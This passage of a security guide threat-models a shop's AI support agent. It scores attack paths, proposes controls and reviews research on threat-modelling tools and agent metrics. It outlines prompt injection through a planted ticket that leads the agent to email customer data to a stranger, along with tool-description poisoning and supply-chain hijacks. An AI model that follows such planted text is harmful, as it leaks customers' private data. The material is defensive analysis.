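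One remedy is to draw an arrow from every source of text to every tool. Four outside parties can put text into the shop's context: customers in the chat, people who write tickets, the translation company and the database package's developers. With four servers, there are 16 arrows, and the planted ticket follows the one from ticket writers to the email server.

Aviv and colleagues provide some evidence about what STRIDE misses. They ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply the checklist, on five designs for a payment system and compared the results with their catalogue of 48 threats. STRIDE-GPT described 19 threats fully and 13 partly, and missed 16. It missed only one of the nine threats in which someone falsely appears to have authorised an action, but four of the ten in which misleading content steers the agent. It found no threats outside the catalogue. However, the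 researchers judged the tool against their own list and ran it only once per design.

### The shop's assets, boundaries and actors

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an agent's assets into sensitive data, credentials, infrastructure and the integrity of its behaviour. The shop's sensitive data are its customer records and tickets. Its credentials are the database password, the access token for the translation server and the key to the mail-delivery service. The infrastructure includes the host's machine and any paid quotas. Integrity covers what the agent tells customers and what it sends in the shop's name.

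The shop can then place the actors at the trust boundaries it has already drawn:

| Boundary | Actors who can reach it |
|---|---|
| Chat window | Malicious user |
| Connection to the model | Network attacker, such as a dishonest reseller |
| Contents of the ticket server | Outsider who plants content |
| Installation of the database server | Malicious server operator; supply-chain compromiser |
| Outgoing mail | Anyone who receives a message, including an outsider waiting for stolen data |
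| Connection to the translation server | Malicious server operator; cross-server attacker; other tenants |
| Network path to outside services | Network attacker |

This step reveals a boundary missing from the original drawing, between the ticket server and the office Wi-Fi, so the shop adds it.

### Six paths, scored

The scores in this example are illustrative. Likelihood is the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in a year, and impact is the damage from that success:

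| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 2% | A minor annoyance |
| 2 | 2% to 10% | A wrong answer or a small loss for one customer |
| 3 | 10% to 30% | One customer's private data leaks |
| 4 | 30% to 70% | Many customers' private data leaks |
| 5 | Over 70% | Every customer record leaks, or the attacker controls the host's machine |

Multiplying the two gives a score from 1 to 25. Before it adds any controls, the shop might rank its paths like this:

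| Actor | Path | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Chat window → order lookup with the shared password → another customer's address | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Outsider who plants content | Support address → ticket text → order lookup → email to the stranger | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Malicious server operator | Translation company → new required field in its schema → customers' email addresses, together with their complaints | 3 | 4 | 12 |
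| Supply-chain compromiser | Hijacked update of the database package → database password → every record | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Network attacker | Office Wi-Fi → ticket server without a login → every ticket | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Cross-server attacker | Translation company's tool description → email tool → copies of outgoing mail | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The malicious user comes first because the attack may take only a polite question. The outsider's likelihood is 4 because 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, give a 63% chance of at least one success. The figure for the supply-chain compromiser is closer to a guess.

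### Three controls and the path that remains

The shop chooses three controls:

1. **A signed customer token.** The host attaches a token that names the customer, and the database and ticket servers return only that customer's records. When the agent handles a ticket, the token names the person who wrote it.
2. **Fixed recipients.** The email server takes the recipient's address from the order or ticket concerned and ignores any address the model supplies.
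3. **Delayed updates.** The shop pins the database package and its dependencies, and waits two weeks before it accepts an update.

The first control has to cover tickets as well as orders, because tickets also contain names and addresses. A two-week wait would have avoided the hostile releases of postmark-mcp, Cline and LiteLLM. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so someone at the shop has to be able to approve those early.

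| Actor | Before | After | Reason for the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | 15 | 3 | The database server refuses orders that belong to someone else |
| Outsider who plants content | 12 | 3 | The ticket's author can reach only their own records |
| Malicious server operator | 12 | 12 | None of the controls applies |
| Supply-chain compromiser | 10 | 5 | Somebody will probably discover a hostile update during the wait |
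| Network attacker | 8 | 4 | The ticket server now refuses requests without a token |
| Cross-server attacker | 8 | 4 | The email server ignores the extra recipient |

Wherever the score fell, the likelihood dropped to 1 and the impact stayed the same. The controls also work together. A stranger could forge a customer's address on a ticket to get a token that names that customer, but the reply would go to the real customer. The token lowered the network attacker's score even though the shop chose it for a different reason.

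The translation company's path now ranks first. Pinning its tool description would reveal the new field, but removing the field might stop the tool from working. Even without the field, the company has to read the complaints to translate them, and it could keep copies. The shop could have the host remove names and order numbers before sending the text, although a complaint can identify someone in other ways. The shop could instead run a translation model on its own machine, which would remove the company but add another package that an attacker might hijack. If the shop accepts the risk, it should record who made that decision and when to review it.

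The table covers one path per actor, and the shop should add others. For instance, the stranger's ticket can still lead the agent to misstate the refund policy. Changes to the system also add paths. If the shop connected a fifth server that paid refunds, a ticket falsely claiming damaged goods could cost the shop money, and none of the three controls would stop it.

### How the ranking changes with deployment

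The Coalition for Secure AI describes three deployment patterns. In an all-local deployment, the client and its servers run on the same machine. In a single-tenant deployment, the client connects over the web to a server used by only one customer. In a multi-tenant deployment, many customers' clients connect to a shared server. The coalition also recommends asking where a server's code comes from and what the server can access, because these affect the risk as much as its location does.

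The shop mixes the patterns. Its database server is local, its translation server is multi-tenant, and its ticket server is closest to single-tenant. Each illustrative score below is for a case where all four servers follow the same pattern and the shop has no controls. The scores for the first two patterns are for a shop that installs and runs the server software itself.

| Path | All-local | Single-tenant | Multi-tenant |
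|---|---|---|---|
| Customer opens another customer's order | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Stranger's ticket gets an address emailed out | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Hijacked update leads to every customer record | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Author or operator of the translation server takes customer data | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Intruder calls a server over the network | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Translation server's description redirects email | 4 | 8 | 8 |
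| Another tenant collects the shop's translations | Not possible | Not possible | 12 |

Moving to the cloud wouldn't change the first two rows, because those attacks depend on a shared password and on text that the agent reads.

In the all-local pattern, a hijacked update ties for first place. Any of the four packages could read the database password from the shared machine, so the attacker has more ways in. An attacker who controls a local server also has less reason to redirect email through the model, because the server can read the files directly. The coalition considers this pattern suitable for development and personal use, but warns that its lack of isolation may make it inadequate for sensitive data or many users.

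In the single-tenant pattern, the network attacker ranks higher because the shop now has to protect servers that strangers can reach. The coalition calls for authentication and encryption between the client and the server, and for storing the client's tokens in the operating system's keychain or a similar secure store. In the multi-tenant pattern, the provider handles more of this work, but the shop depends on it to isolate customers from one another. The coalition suggests that the shop choose a server hosted by the company whose service the shop uses, such as GitHub's own server for GitHub, which would leave the shop with one fewer company to trust.

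Published severity scores also depend on the scenario. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) gives a higher score to an attack that wastes a model's tokens when the attacker needs no special privileges. Aviv and colleagues scored the reuse of a payment approval at 6.3 out of 10 when one agent handled the purchase, and at 6.7 when several agents could reuse it at once.

### How far to trust the scores

Scores like these are judgements, even when they come from a more elaborate formula. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* used DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 0 to 10 and adds the ratings. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50. Exposed configuration files scored only 10, with zero for both damage and affected users, although GitGuardian found many working secrets in such files. Some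 rankings were based on the authors' own understanding and others on an existing list of vulnerabilities. *TRACE* notes that DREAD has fallen out of favour because it is so subjective.

Aviv and colleagues asked eight experts from universities and industry to score a sample of their threats using a rubric of 21 specific questions. The experts' answers produced the same severity band as the original rating in 111 of 120 cases. This shows that the rubric gives consistent ratings, but not that the threats it rates highest do the most damage in practice.

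Multiplying likelihood by impact can also give very different risks the same score. On the shop's scale, a near-certain annoyance and a small chance of losing every customer record both score 5, even though the second is more serious. A small change in one estimate can also alter the ranking. If the shop raised the likelihood of a hijacked update from 2 to 3, that path would tie for first place. It makes sense to review any path with an impact of 5 separately, whatever its total.

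The likelihood of any attack that works through text also depends on the model, so changing the model could move the outsider's path by one or more likelihood bands. The same model can respond differently to the same text, so *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) ran each attack several times and reported an uncertainty range with each model's score.

A table with one actor per row can also hide attacks that need two actors. Suppose the employee who configures the agent switches off the token check, and an outsider then plants a ticket. The outsider's path would score 12 again, but the table lists it as 3. An attack tree, which splits an attacker's goal into smaller goals joined by AND or OR (*ThreatForest*, 2026), shows such combinations. The shop's tree might start with "a stranger obtains a customer's address", with one branch that requires both "someone disables the token check" and "the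 agent follows a planted ticket". The shop could then see that its two best results depend on the same setting, and require a second person to approve any change to it.

### Do threat models find more problems?

The most direct evidence comes from *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested two threat-modelling tools on two applications whose developers had deliberately included a total of 70 security flaws. One of the applications was for banking and had an AI customer-support feature. The researchers gave the tools descriptions and diagrams of each application but not the list of flaws. An expert then counted how many of the flaws were described in the threats the tools produced.

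| Tool | Cloud application | Banking app | AI support flaws in the banking app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, based on STRIDE | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 | 0 of 10 |
| ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model | 7 of 7 | 58 of 63 | 10 of 10 |

ThreMoLIA also draws on STRIDE, but combines it with several other catalogues, including three that cover AI or machine learning. The result supports adding AI-specific threats to a conventional checklist. But Adamov's team developed ThreMoLIA, and its banking score combines two configurations, while Microsoft's tool ran once. The score also didn't penalise irrelevant threats, which would have favoured a tool that produced a very long list.

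*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which teams that applied STRIDE to exchanges between elements did better than teams that applied it to each element separately. That fits the weakness described above, since attacks on agents often depend on what passes between components.

None of these studies tested a list of actors, and there seems to be no published comparison of threat models built with and without one. The case for starting from actors therefore rests on argument, not on evidence that it uncovers more flaws.

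Such a test would need systems whose flaws are already known. *AgentLens* (2026), which audits the code of AI agents, found vulnerabilities in real agents but couldn't establish how many it had missed.

### Testing the paths and measuring the agent

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's attack surface into infrastructure, tools, the agent's behaviour and the model, and argues that no single method suits all four. The attack paths at the shop also need different tests. A network scan can show whether the ticket server accepts requests without a login, but someone has to read the translation company's schema to notice an unnecessary field. Testing the planted ticket takes many trials with varied wording, because one refusal is weak evidence that the agent will refuse again.

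Scanners alone won't cover the whole list. Shen and colleagues compared five security tools with the threats in *MCP-38* and concluded that together they covered at most 18 of the 38. But their table shows the tools covering only ten different threats, and indirect prompt injection isn't among them.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed a set of metrics that a business can calculate from an agent's logs and a diagram of its system. These are the most relevant to tool use:

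| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate | Share of test scenarios in which the agent takes an action that breaks policy |
| Policy adherence rate | Share of all the agent's actions that comply with policy |
| Out-of-role action rate | Share of actions that the agent's assigned role doesn't allow |
| Privilege escalation distance | Fewest steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action |
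| Time to contain | Time from the start of an incident until someone or something stops it |
| Patch half-life | Time until half of the vulnerable installations have a fix |
| Cost-exploit susceptibility | Expected cost of a given attacker's activity over a fixed period |

The unsafe action rate and the policy adherence rate can give very different impressions of the same agent. Suppose the shop runs 200 hostile scenarios, in which the agent takes 1,000 actions in total, and ten scenarios each lead to one forbidden action. The unsafe action rate is 10/200, or 5%, while the policy adherence rate, which a supplier could truthfully advertise, is 990/1,000, or 99%.

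The unsafe action rate also depends on how many times each scenario is run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running each scenario several times and counting it as unsafe if any run fails, because an attacker can also try again. If every scenario had an independent 5% chance of failure per run, five runs would give an unsafe action rate of about 23%. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same number of runs.

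Privilege escalation distance is the fewest steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action on a graph of the system. At the shop, a stranger's ticket enters the model's context, and the context can prompt a call to the email tool, so the distance is two. Requiring an employee to approve every email would lengthen that route to three steps, but the distance would still be two if the ticket could prompt a refund without approval.

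The metric helps find short routes that nobody had noticed, but it measures progress poorly. Each step counts equally, so a filter that misses half of all attacks adds as much distance as a check that never fails. The shop's three controls cut the outsider's score from 12 to 3, but the distance stayed at two. The attacker can no longer choose who receives the email, but the ticket can still prompt the agent to send one.
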